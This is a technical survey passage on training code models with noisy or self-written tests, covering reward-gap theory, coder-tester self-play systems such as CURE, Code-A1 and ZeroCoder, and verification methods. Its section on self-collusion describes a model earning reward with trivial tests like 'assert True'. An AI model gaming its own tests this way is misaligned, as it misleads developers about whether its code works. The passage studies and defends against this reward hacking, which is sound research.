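*Rate or Fate?* turns this into a prediction about the course of training. Let w be the share of wrong programs (1 − c) and η the learning rate. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program,

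rate of change of w = −η · (a − b)/σ · w²(1 − w)²

Everything on the right except a − b is positive when w is between 0 and 1, so the share of wrong programs shrinks towards zero if a exceeds b and grows towards 100% if b exceeds a. As long as a − b stays positive, errors in the reward change how quickly the model learns but not where it ends up. The paper's main theorem extends this to several kinds of correct and wrong programs.

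The theorem assumes small training steps and newly sampled programs at every step. It describes the average direction of training and leaves out the randomness of small groups. It also treats each problem separately and assumes that all wrong programs for a problem have the same chance of passing. If the model never produces a correct program, the reward has no correct behavior to strengthen. Some developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes the share of wrong programs settle between the two extremes. This can prevent a complete collapse but doesn't make a misleading reward useful.

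To test the prediction, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the results of the full test suites as correct and changed them at random to produce chosen values of a and b. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| Correct programs accepted (a) | Wrong programs accepted (b) | a − b | pass@1 after training |
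|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The effect of training clearly reverses at a reward gap of zero. A gap of 0.3 still improved the model, while a gap of only −0.1 destroyed almost all its ability. The experiment doesn't confirm that noisy and clean rewards lead to the same final accuracy, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended.

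In the two settings with a gap of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The paper presents this as support for its formula for late training, but the formula predicts the reverse. According to the formula, the share of wrong programs eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the tests accept every correct program, but only in proportion to 1/t if they reject some.

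The gap divided by σ explains the result better. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, about 4% of all programs pass in the first setting and 74% in the second. σ is therefore about 0.19 in the first setting and 0.44 in the second, so the model should initially learn more than twice as fast in the first. The experiment used groups of only eight programs, which would reduce this advantage but not reverse it.

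Zhang cites another experiment, by Plesner and colleagues, in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little damage. Those errors changed from one training pass to the next, unlike the errors of a fixed test suite.

### Problems on which the reward points the wrong way

Averages of a and b over a whole dataset can hide problems on which the reward favours wrong programs. If a model misreads a problem the same way in its tests and in some of its programs, the programs with the misreading pass and correct programs fail, so a is near 0 on that problem. If nearly all the wrong programs contain that misreading, b is near 1, and training rewards the error. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment.

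Suppose that 12 of 16 programs are correct and the other four are based on the same misreading as the tests. The four wrong programs get positive advantages and the 12 correct ones get negative advantages. If only one program is based on the misreading, its advantage is more than twice as large as that of each wrong program in the first case, so training strongly reinforces the one mistake of a model that was right 15 times out of 16. If all 16 programs are based on the misreading, they all pass and their advantages are zero, so training neither reinforces nor corrects the mistake.

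Suppose that 10 problems in 100 have such tests, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.90, and the other 90 have good tests, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.05. On average, a is 0.86 and b is 0.135. The difference of about 0.73 is higher than in the second row of the noise experiment, where the model improved by almost 6 points. But on the 10 problems with bad tests, the difference is −0.85. The formula predicts that the model will learn to get those problems wrong while its overall score rises.

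Training can favour a bug even when the tests' expected outputs are correct. Suppose that 20% of the programs for a problem are correct, 30% share one bug that the tests never catch, and 50% contain bugs that the tests always catch. All correct programs pass, and so do 37.5% of wrong ones, so the gap between the two pass rates is 0.625. The simple formula predicts that the wrong programs will disappear. However, programs with the uncaught bug earn the same reward as correct ones. According to *Rate or Fate?*, when several kinds of program earn equal rewards, training eventually concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. If the correct programs are all of one kind, training would concentrate on the programs with the uncaught bug.

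*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) gives experimental evidence that the pattern of errors matters. The researchers specified systematic errors by hand for a relatively simple task. Training slowed down, stopped improving early or collapsed, depending on the pattern. Neither the overall error rate nor a − b predicted these outcomes well. The paper lists code generation as a setting that still needs testing.

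Accepted errors were also unevenly spread in Zhang's experiment. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and found 77 problems on which some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for these problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% for the other 173 problems. About half of all rewarded programs that failed the extra tests came from 18 problems. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so all the positive advantage went to suspect programs.

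Zhang then divided the 128 held-out MBPP problems in the same way. The model trained with the extra tests was ahead by 1.6 points on the 47 problems whose original tests had accepted suspect programs, and by only 0.03 on the other 81. This is weak evidence of local harm that an average hides, because Zhang made the comparison after seeing the data, five problems accounted for 60% of the difference, and the DeepSeek model showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

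### Do errors build up over training?

With a fixed test suite, errors would build up if training made the kinds of wrong program that the suite accepts more common. Zhang didn't see this happen over 400 steps. In the main model, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the margin of error. The share was also flat for the Meta model and fell slightly for the DeepSeek model.

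Zhang next trained the DeepSeek and Meta models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and tracked how often wrong programs were the only ones in a group to earn a reward. Again there was no detectable increase. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 3.4 percentage points over the whole run for the DeepSeek model, but only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise of four points for the Meta model. The results are evidence against rapid growth in small models on short exercises, but they leave open what happens in longer runs with larger models.

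Self-written tests add another way for errors to build up, because the model that learns from one round's errors also writes the next round's tests. Repeating the earlier calculation for misread tasks over several rounds shows how this could work. Let w now be the chance that the model misreads a particular problem, independently for the program and the tests. With only one possible misreading, the wrong share among accepted programs is

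w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Suppose that after fine-tuning on the accepted programs, the model misreads the problem exactly this often, in both its programs and its tests.

| Misread at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

The outcome depends on which reading of the problem is more common at the start. The reward gap, a − b, leads to the same threshold. If the model writes new tests at every step, a is 1 − w and b is w, where w is the fraction of the time the model misreads the problem. The gap is then 1 − 2w, which is negative when the model misreads the problem more than half the time.

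Suppose a training set has 80 problems on which 20% of the model's programs start out wrong, and 20 problems on which 60% do. The average share of wrong programs falls from 28% to 17% after two rounds, then rises to 19% after the third. Overall accuracy improves from 72% to 81%, even though the model now gets the 20 problems that started at 60% wrong almost every time. Real training is less tidy because a model learns from all its problems together, and reading one correctly may help with another. If the model's programs and tests also tend to share misreadings within a round, the filter would correct less than the table suggests.

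The Sol-Ver paper reports results for each round of training a single model as both coder and tester. The average can rise even when the pattern in this calculation is present, so detecting the pattern would require trusted tests and a separate record for each problem.

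## Can a coder and a tester train each other without a trusted answer?

Joint training improves a model's tests along with its programs, in the hope that better tests will stop errors from building up. The coder writes programs and the tester writes tests. They can be two separate models or one model given different prompts. Better tests should reject more of the coder's mistakes, and better programs should make it clearer which tests are right. But the coder and tester can also converge on wrong answers, or on tests so easy that every program passes.

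### Why the reward can favour easy tests

Suppose a model earns one reward for writing a program that passes its tests and another for writing tests that its program passes. The test "assert True" passes whatever the program does, so the model can earn both rewards without making progress on the problem. Researchers call this self-collusion. The model doesn't need to plan it, because training makes any output that earned a high reward more likely. Under GRPO, such a test would also stop the coder from learning, because every program would earn the same reward.

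*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a single model can see the program it is testing. The model can then choose a test that the program will pass, and the reward for passing makes up for any penalty for a weak test. The paper's main comparisons don't include such a model, so they don't show how often this happens.

A tester can end up writing easy tests even when it is a separate model from the coder. In one of the Code-A1 trials, the tester's reward did not depend on the coder's success, only on how many of its tests were valid when checked against a reference solution. It still settled on trivial tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, warn of the same result if a tester is rewarded whenever all the correct programs pass. A reward for validity alone favours easy tests because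 they are more likely to be valid than demanding ones.

One defence developers use is to hide the program from the tester. This prevents the misguidance effect, in which a bug in the program gets copied into the test's expected output. But it also makes the program's weak points harder to target, and the tester can still write "assert True", which passes whatever the program does.

Another defence is to reward tests that correct programs pass and wrong programs fail. A test that accepts every program then receives little reward, but training requires some way to identify the correct programs.

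With opposing rewards, the tester gains when the coder's program fails. This removes the reward for easy tests but rewards wrong ones, because almost every program fails a test with a made-up expected output. Something therefore has to check the tests. Most systems, including several that their developers describe as self-play, use a reference solution or official tests.

### Joint training with trusted tests

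Wang, Yang and colleagues built a system called CURE. Each of its training problems comes with trusted tests but no reference solution. A single model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests, and CURE runs the programs on both the new tests and the trusted ones. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, so the model can't raise that reward by writing easy tests.

The CURE team derived the tester's reward by asking when a correct program will pass more self-written tests than a wrong one. Let q be the chance that a test has the right expected output. Let g be the chance that a wrong program passes a test with the right output, and h the chance that it passes a test with a wrong output. A correct program is assumed to pass every right test and fail every wrong one. On average, each test then puts the correct program ahead by

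μ = q(1 − g) − (1 − q)h

The first term counts correct tests that catch the wrong program. The second counts shared errors, where the wrong program passes because the test is wrong in the same way. If μ is positive and the tests are independent, enough of them will almost certainly score the correct program above the wrong one. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

With q = 0.5 and g = 0.4, for example, μ is 0.25 when h is 0.1 but −0.05 when h is 0.7. In the CodeT experiments, the margin was negative on the smallest-sum problem, where the wrong programs passed more tests than the correct ones. The CURE team expect wrong tests to favour wrong programs only rarely, with three exceptions: inaccurate tests, ambiguous descriptions, and problems with only two possible answers, where a wrong test and a wrong program can easily agree.

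To estimate how much each test contributes to μ, CURE treats a program as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. A test that accepts every correct program gets one point for each wrong program it rejects. If it rejects even one correct program, it instead loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose three of eight programs are correct. A test that accepts those three and rejects four of the five wrong ones gets 4 points, while "assert True" gets none. A test that rejects one correct program and accepts two wrong ones gets −2.

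After training on about 4,500 problems, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reportedly improved by 5.3% at writing correct programs, and by 9.0% when they used their own tests to choose among several programs. A trained tester was also used to supply the rewards for training another model, with results close to those from trusted tests. This second training run needed no trusted tests, but the tester had already been trained with them.

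### Joint training with reference solutions

Code-A1 trains two copies of one Qwen2.5-Coder model, one as the coder and one as the tester, on 9,688 difficult problems, each with a reference solution. The coder writes eight programs per problem. The tester reads each program and writes suites of five tests aimed at its weak points. Code-A1 then runs the reference solution on every test input and uses its output to replace any wrong expected output.

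The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the corrected tests and on a stored collection of tests that earlier programs failed. Half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its tests were valid as written. The other half is higher when the coder does worse on the new tests than on the stored ones.

In one problem, the coder had to write a program that lists every set of three numbers that adds up to a target, without repeats. The program passed the dataset's tests but mishandled lists with many equal numbers. After training, the tester exposed the bug with inputs such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

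The table gives the average score across HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. In the self-play version, one model is both coder and tester, and it cannot see the program when it writes tests.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Dataset's tests | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| Self-play | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

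Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but at 7 billion parameters the three training methods were within 0.35 points of one another. The Code-A1 paper describes the dataset's tests as human-annotated. However, the tests come from KodCode, whose title calls it a synthetic dataset, so the result is not clear evidence of an advantage over human tests.

The self-play version also seems to have kept the reference solution's corrections. Its scores therefore say little about self-play without a trusted answer.

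Seeing the program helped the tester. When Code-A1's smallest tester couldn't see it, the coder's HumanEval+ score fell from 72.69% to 68.66%, and its average fell from 56.95% to 55.00%. Self-play, whose tester couldn't see the program either, averaged 55.88%. Splitting the work between two models may therefore have brought no benefit, although chance differences between training runs could also explain the 0.88-point gap.

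*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that does see the program. Its method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), avoids collusion as CURE does, by scoring programs only on the dataset's tests. The training data is 6,318 problems from TACO, each with at least 50 tests and a solution that passes all of them.

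In the first stage, the tester earns a reward if the reference solution passes its test and the test is not a copy of an example in the description. This again favours easy tests, so the second stage adds a condition. The tester receives a wrong program written by the current coder, and that program must fail the test. Small models almost never manage this at first, and they learn little from a reward that is nearly always zero. The researchers therefore switched to the second stage only when about 75% of the tests were valid.

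The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 14.4% to 24.1% on TACO and from 28.6% to 37.0% on LiveCodeBench. For the smaller model, joint training also led to a higher pass@1 than training on programs alone for the same number of steps. Xu and colleagues list the need for a verified solution as a limitation of their method.

Absolute Zero, another self-play system from 2025, gets its expected outputs by running code. If a task asks what a program returns for a given input, running the program gives the right answer by definition. Like the puzzles of Haluptzok and colleagues, these tasks need no human solutions, but they don't cover requests in ordinary language.

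### Sol-Ver's rounds of agreement

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, without human solutions or tests. Their system, Sol-Ver, repeats the following steps:

1. The model reads pieces of open-source code and writes programming problems inspired by them. After the removal of duplicates, there were 103,280 problems.
2. The model writes several programs for each problem.
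3. It writes test inputs and predicts each expected output several times, reasoning from the description and the input. The most common prediction becomes the expected output.
4. Sol-Ver selects tests that together run many branches of the program and expect varied outputs. A program that always returns True will then fail.
5. If at least one program passes all the selected tests, Sol-Ver treats that program and the tests as correct and fine-tunes the model on them.
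6. A further training stage uses pairs of better and worse answers. For the coder, the worse answer is a program that failed the accepted tests. For the tester, it is an expected output that lost the vote.

In the first round, only 45% of the problems had a program that passed all its tests. The table shows results after each full round, measured with each benchmark's official tests.

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
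|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP problems solved | 38.60% | 40.80% | 40.80% | 41.00% |
| LiveCodeBench problems solved | 18.23% | 25.97% | 26.38% | 27.24% |
| Correct expected outputs, MBPP | 42.68% | 49.50% | 51.01% | 51.76% |
| Correct expected outputs, LiveCodeBench | 20.14% | 37.09% | 40.65% | 41.50% |
| Wrong programs accepted, MBPP | 12.75% | 10.32% | 10.06% | 9.60% |
| Wrong programs accepted, LiveCodeBench | 20.76% | 19.34% | 19.05% | 18.63% |

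Most of the improvement in coding came in the first round. The starting model had no instruction training, so part of it may come from learning how to answer this kind of prompt. The gain on MBPP is also small, about 12 problems if the researchers used the usual 500-problem test set.

The acceptance rule did matter, though. Lin and colleagues relaxed it in the first round so that the better program in each training pair had to pass only some of its tests.

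| Share of tests the better program had to pass | Training pairs | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0% | 25,525 | 36.00% | 22.41% |
| More than 50% | 20,457 | 37.00% | 25.75% |
| More than 75% | 13,158 | 40.80% | 26.18% |
| 100% | 12,525 | 40.80% | 25.97% |

With the loosest rule, the model had twice as much data but did worse on MBPP than before any training.

The last two rows of the earlier table show the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, which the paper calls a false positive rate. It was measured on 400 programs per benchmark that had failed the official tests. On LiveCodeBench, the share of correct expected outputs doubled but the false positive rate fell by only about a tenth, so the tests became much more accurate without getting much better at catching wrong programs.

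The original model wrote all 400 wrong programs, so the figures don't show whether the later testers catch the later coder's mistakes, including any that the two have come to share through training. The proportion of programs that passed their own tests rose with each round. Lin and colleagues attribute this to more accurate expected outputs, and the benchmark results support that explanation, but the pass rate would also rise if the coder and tester increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

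Some of the tester's mistakes did disappear. One problem is to find the number of whole minutes in a given number of seconds. For 3,781 seconds, the tester's expected answer was 3 minutes in the first round, 61 in the second, and 63, which is correct, in the third.

### ZeroCoder's consensus rewards

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative experiment, because it also trained the same models with trusted answers for comparison. It uses one model as both coder and tester, and takes its problems from APPS without the solutions or tests.

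For each problem, the model makes eight attempts at a program and eight at tests, and every program runs on every test. A rule called a selector then picks a consensus set of programs that are probably correct. Fan and colleagues tried three selectors. MaxPass takes the programs that pass the most tests, and CodeT uses the grouping described earlier. B4 uses Bayesian statistics to estimate which combination of correct programs and tests best explains the results.

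A program earns a reward of 1 if it is in the consensus set. A test earns 1 point if a program from that set passes it, plus up to 1.5 points for rejecting copies of that program with small bugs added. The extra points discourage tests such as "assert True". Awarding them doesn't require a trusted answer, but it relies on the consensus program being correct.

Before training, Fan and colleagues removed problems whose test results varied too little, as measured by the rank of the matrix showing which programs passed which tests. If a model misreads a problem the same way in all its programs and tests, every program passes every test, so the rank is 1 and the filter removes the problem. The filter left about 1,000 to 1,400 of the 5,000 problems for each model.

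The table shows the average score on six groups of problems from MBPP, LiveCodeBench, APPS and Codeforces, judged by official tests. "Coder only" means the model learned to write programs that pass its own tests, but was not trained as a tester.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| Coder only, fixed self-written tests | 17.1% | 29.6% | 31.1% |
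| Coder only, new self-written tests at each step | 16.6% | 30.3% | 32.9% |
| ZeroCoder, worst selector | 18.8% | 33.5% | 35.1% |
| ZeroCoder, best selector | 20.2% | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems | 21.1% | 35.8% | 42.2% |
| Trusted solutions and tests | 21.6% | 35.4% | 43.2% |

The simplest form of self-improvement with self-written tests is to train only the coder on them. This made all three models worse, though the drop was slight for Qwen3-4B.

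Joint training raised the average score for all three models with every selector, including both settings of B4. The 7-billion-parameter model gained between 0.4 and 5.1 points, depending on the selector setting, compared with 8.5 points from trusted answers. A developer without official tests would not know which selector to use, so the best result overstates what they could expect. Across the four selector settings, this model gained 2.2 points on average.

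Even the 39.8% may be partly luck. When Fan and colleagues repeated that run with ten labelled problems as an extra source of rewards, the score was only 37.1%. Ten correct examples are unlikely to harm a model, so scores probably vary by a few points from run to run.

During training, the researchers used official tests to check the consensus sets on 300 problems. The share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes grew. They call this selector drift and attribute it to the selectors' fixed assumptions, which become less accurate as the coder and tester change.

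The version with ten labelled problems adjusts B4 before every training step. It tries 80 combinations of two settings and keeps the one with which B4 most often picks a program that passes the official tests. One setting represents an assumption about shared errors, namely how rarely wrong programs pass wrong tests. The ten problems also provide ordinary rewards, but when they were used without this adjustment, the best selector reached only 37.4% on the largest model. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from updating the selector's assumptions during training.

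This version also depended heavily on the reward for catching artificial bugs. Without it, the largest model scored 35.3% instead of 42.2%, hardly better than before training.

Training without any labels gave mixed results on hard problems. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11 of 60 competition problems from APPS. After training, it solved 11 with one selector setting and between 7 and 10 with the other three. On 300 Codeforces problems, however, it went from solving 24 to solving between 26 and 41.

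### What training without trusted answers has achieved

The table lists what each system relies on during training. All of the systems also depend on a model pretrained on human code.

| System | Training problems | What determines the coder's reward | Trusted anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | About 4,500 | Official tests | Official tests |
| Code-A1 | 9,688 from KodCode | Self-written tests, corrected | Reference solutions |
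| TCS | 6,318 from TACO | Official tests | Reference solutions and official tests |
| Absolute Zero | Written by the model | Results of execution | Program execution |
| Sol-Ver | 103,280 written by the model | Self-written tests | None |
| ZeroCoder | About 1,000–1,400 from APPS | Agreement between programs and tests | None |
| ZeroCoder, adjusted | The same | Agreement, with an adjusted selector | Ten problems with solutions and tests |

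Other researchers have also tried to do without expected outputs. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) proposes ConSelf, which trains a model using only problem descriptions and test inputs. It looks for agreement among the model's own programs and tries to leave out problems on which all of them are wrong. *CoSPlay* (2026) has a model's own programs and tests evaluate each other without a trusted answer, but only to improve its answers to the current problem, not to train the model.

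Sol-Ver and ZeroCoder show that a small model can improve at short Python problems without a trusted answer in its training loop. Both teams confirmed the improvement with official tests not used in training. The evidence for ZeroCoder is more convincing because its method raised the average score for three models, and simpler methods made the same models worse.

Sol-Ver ran for only three rounds and ZeroCoder for only 150 training steps, and neither used a model with more than eight billion parameters. Larger models might write better tests, but their remaining mistakes could be harder to expose. Neither experiment included repairs to real software projects, where descriptions are often easier to misread.

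It is also unclear whether the models learned to solve new problems. A reward for consensus makes a model more likely to write programs that it already writes fairly often. A model that solves a problem in six of ten attempts might learn to solve it almost every time, while one that never solves it gets no correct program to learn from. Both teams measured success with a single answer per problem, which doesn't distinguish greater consistency from new ability. Comparing pass@k at large k before and after training would help separate the two.

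The averages can also hide problems on which training made the model worse, as the APPS competition results suggest. Developers need trusted tests to find these problems, choose a selector and decide when to stop training. The ZeroCoder results suggest that a developer who has even ten labelled problems for these purposes would benefit from also using them during training.

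## Which checks catch errors that code and tests share?

When a model makes the same mistake in its code and its tests, the code passes. Another check can catch the mistake only if it works differently from those tests, for example by calculating the answer another way, trying other inputs or having the task description interpreted again from scratch. Misread descriptions are the hardest errors to catch because most checks start from the same description and often use the same model.

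### Comparing a fast program with a slow one

Competition problems usually have a time limit, so a solution needs an efficient algorithm. A brute-force program, which tries every possibility, is often much easier to write, and on small inputs it finishes quickly enough to supply expected outputs.

An example from He and colleagues uses an AtCoder problem about two rows with the same number of cards, each showing a letter or @. A player may rearrange each row and must replace every @ with one of the letters a, t, c, o, d, e and r. The program has to decide whether the player can make the rows identical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, could not solve this directly, but it wrote a correct brute-force program that tries all seven letters for every @. Four @s in each row give 7⁸ combinations, or about 5.8 million, and each additional @ multiplies that number by seven.

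An efficient program would count letters instead. Suppose it checks that each row has enough @ symbols to cover its missing letters, but not that @ can become those letters. For the rows "b" and "@", it outputs "Yes", even though @ can't become "b". The brute-force program tries the seven allowed letters, finds no match and outputs "No", which exposes the mistake. But if the model treats @ as able to stand for any letter, its brute-force program will try all 26 and output "Yes" too.

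In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much easier it is for a model to write a brute-force program than an efficient one. They asked ChatGPT for both and judged the programs only by their answers, ignoring time limits.

| Collection | Brute-force programs correct | Efficient programs correct |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval | 70.1% | 72.5% |

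Brute force has no advantage on HumanEval, where the exercises need little knowledge of algorithms. A wrong program there is more likely to come from a misunderstanding or a forgotten case, and the same model could repeat that mistake in a second program.

ALGO uses a brute-force program as a stand-in reference solution. The model rewrites this program until it passes the official examples, then writes a generator for random inputs with at most ten items per variable. CodeT solved 2.1% of CodeContests problems with one submission. ALGO, choosing among the same Codex programs, had 2.6 times that success rate, or about 5.5%. On LeetCode, ALGO's verdicts agreed with the online judge only 75% of the time, even though 88.5% of its brute-force programs were correct. Part of the gap is probably due to programs that passed on ALGO's small inputs but were too slow for the judge's larger ones.

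In 2025, He and colleagues adapted ALGO for problems without a reference solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a brute-force program, ten small inputs meant to break plausible solutions, and one input of the maximum permitted size. The brute-force program supplies the expected outputs for the small inputs. The large input has no expected output and is used only to catch slow programs, so a fast program that gives wrong answers only on large inputs would still pass.

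The paper compares its brute-force method with AceCoder, which has Claude write 20 complete tests and a Qwen model write a solution, then discards every test the solution fails. On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each, the false positive rate was 32.5% for AceCoder and 17.7% for the brute-force method. The paper does not define this rate, but it is most likely the share of wrong programs accepted. Both methods rejected 2–3% of correct programs. By the precision formula, if a model solves a problem 30% of the time, about 44% of the programs AceCoder accepts would be wrong, compared with 30% for the brute-force method.

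The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the brute-force reference. In one problem, the task is to find the price of the most expensive meal made of a main dish and a side dish, when some combinations are forbidden. AceCoder's tests had at most five dishes of each kind, so they accepted a program that checks every pair. The other method's large input has 100,000 of each, or ten billion pairs, and would catch the slow program without a brute-force reference.

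### Asking the model again

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal occasional mistakes. ConVerTest, the system Taherkhani and colleagues built to clean up tests a model wrote itself, takes a majority vote on each test and then cross-checks the tests against the model's programs.

The model writes the inputs first. Taherkhani and colleagues argue that a model asked for inputs and outputs together may choose simple inputs whose outputs it can easily predict. The table shows the share of valid tests after each step.

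| Benchmark and model | Test written in one step | Input first, then output | With majority vote | After cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 35% | 45% | 51% | 90% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 70% | 76% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5-mini | 61% | 68% | 72% | 86% |
| LBPP, Gemma | 38% | 45% | 53% | 84% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 54% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| LBPP, GPT-5-mini | 70% | 74% | 77% | 84% |

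The vote added 3 to 13 percentage points and the cross-check added 7 to 39. Running the tests against programs was therefore more useful than asking for the same output again, especially for Gemma, the weakest of the three models.

The published percentages can also be used to estimate roughly how many invalid tests survived the cross-check. Out of 100 tests by GPT-5-mini on LBPP, 77 were valid, and ConVerTest kept 96% of those, or about 74. These made up 84% of the final suite, so about 14 of the original 23 invalid tests, or about 61%, also survived. The same calculation gives 19% for Gemma. On BigCodeBench-Hard, about 40% of GPT-5-mini's invalid tests survived and about 10% of Gemma's.

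GPT-5-mini wrote fewer invalid tests than Gemma, but each of its invalid tests was three or four times as likely as one of Gemma's to agree with the program that ConVerTest chose. A stronger model may make fewer random mistakes, so consistent misreadings account for more of those that remain. Unclear descriptions could also produce this pattern if the model consistently picks a reasonable reading that differs from the reference solution's. Either way, a good model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence than its low error rate suggests.

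ConVerTest also has the model question and revise its draft programs, but this had little effect on the share of surviving tests that were valid. Without this step, that share stayed the same in four of the six cases, rose by one point in another and fell by three in the last. Skipping the step did make ConVerTest discard more valid tests in all six cases, because the unrevised programs failed them. The step therefore improves the programs but seems to leave most shared errors in place.

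Taking a majority vote among attempts increases the chance of error when most attempts contain the same misreading. Suppose there is only one way to misread a problem and the model makes nine independent attempts. If it misreads the problem 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2% of the time, but at a misreading rate of 60%, the majority will be wrong 73% of the time, and more votes would bring that figure closer to 100%.

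Rewording the description may help if its wording caused the misreading. *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024) presents a check that paraphrases the description, has the model write a program from each version, and compares the programs' results. The check detected 75% of GPT-4's wrong programs on HumanEval, with a false positive rate of 8.6%, presumably the share of correct programs it flagged as wrong. On a problem a model solves 30% of the time, a filter with those rates would reduce the share of wrong programs from 70% to 39%.

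Changing the prompt did little to reduce shared failures in the 2026 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues. Their prompts did not reword the problem, however, so the two results do not directly conflict. A model that misreads the problem can also repeat the misreading in every paraphrase it writes.

### Rules in place of expected outputs

Property-based tests check outputs against a general rule instead of an exact answer. Claessen and Hughes published QuickCheck, an early tool for such tests, in 2000. The writer of a property-based test must supply the property, a generator of valid inputs, and an oracle that decides whether an output obeys the property (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*).

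The smallest-sum problem from the CodeT experiments shows how this can expose a shared error. For the list [-1, -2], the wrong programs returned −2 as the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers. The following rule catches them:

assert smallest_sum(numbers) <= sum(numbers)

The smallest sum of any run in a list can't be greater than the sum of the whole list, because the whole list is itself a run. The list [-1, -2] sums to −3, so the program's answer of −2 fails this check. The model can write the rule without finding the smallest sum for any list, which is the step where it made the mistake.

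The generator matters as much as the rule. If the generator produced only positive numbers, the rule would accept any program that returned the sum of some run, because no run could add up to more than the whole list. The rule also accepts results that are far too small. A program that returned −1,000,000 for every short list of small numbers would pass, so the suite needs another rule requiring the result to equal the sum of a run in the list.

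A model that misreads the task can also write the wrong rule. If it thought the problem asked for the smallest single number, it might require the result to appear in the list. That rule would reject the correct answer for [-1, -2] and accept the wrong one.

Naziri and colleagues tested ten large programs, including databases, compilers and deep learning libraries, with two systems that use language models to write property-based tests. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' training data ended. The programs' developers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23. The confirmed bugs came from all five kinds of software in the study, so the method isn't limited to short exercises.

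The systems did worse when they could observe little of what a program was doing. Specialized fuzzers, which generate large numbers of unusual inputs, also ran more of the code in the compilers and PostgreSQL, a widely used database, than the systems did. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the fuzzers' inputs with properties written by a model, so that each handles the part it does better.

This is good evidence that model-written properties can find real bugs, but people reviewed the bug reports before anyone changed the software. A training filter would act on every failed property automatically, so false alarms matter more. Holloway and colleagues used such tests to find faulty reference solutions, so even checking against a trusted answer doesn't always show whether the program or the property is wrong. Neither study trained a model on programs selected with properties.

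### Requirements nobody asked for

A stricter tester can also invent requirements, which was the most common fault in the sample of invalid tests that Taherkhani and colleagues classified. In the delivery-fee exercise, a tester looking for unusual cases might require an error message for a negative order total. If the description doesn't mention negative totals, a correct program that returns the ordinary fee would fail. A program with the wrong comparison at 50 euros could pass if its author had invented the same requirement and the suite contained no order of exactly 50 euros.

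Counting the kinds of behaviour a suite tests is a poor way to judge a tester, because a suite with many invented requirements can test more kinds than one that follows the description. Taherkhani and colleagues expect their cross-check to remove most invented requirements, since a program that follows the description should fail the tests for them. The cross-check can't catch a requirement that the program's author also invented.

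A developer could instead make the tester quote the sentence in the description that supports each expected output, and discard tests that have no such quote. This would remove tests that expect the error message for negative totals, but it could keep a wrong test if the tester quoted a sentence it had misread. It would also remove some useful tests of behaviour that the description only implies.

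### Another model as tester

A second model may generate tests for inputs that the first missed, or correctly interpret a description that the first misinterpreted. In the CodeT experiments, CodeGen's results improved with tests from a stronger model, but those tests were also better and more numerous, so the gain doesn't show that different training helps.

He et al. replaced GPT-4o with three other models to write test inputs for 500 AtCoder problems, but still used human solutions to produce the expected outputs. On the hardest problems, precision was 84.2% with GPT-4o's inputs, 93.2% with Claude Sonnet 4's, 87.1% with Kimi K2's and 76.8% with Qwen3-Coder's. All four test sets accepted at least 96% of correct programs for these problems.

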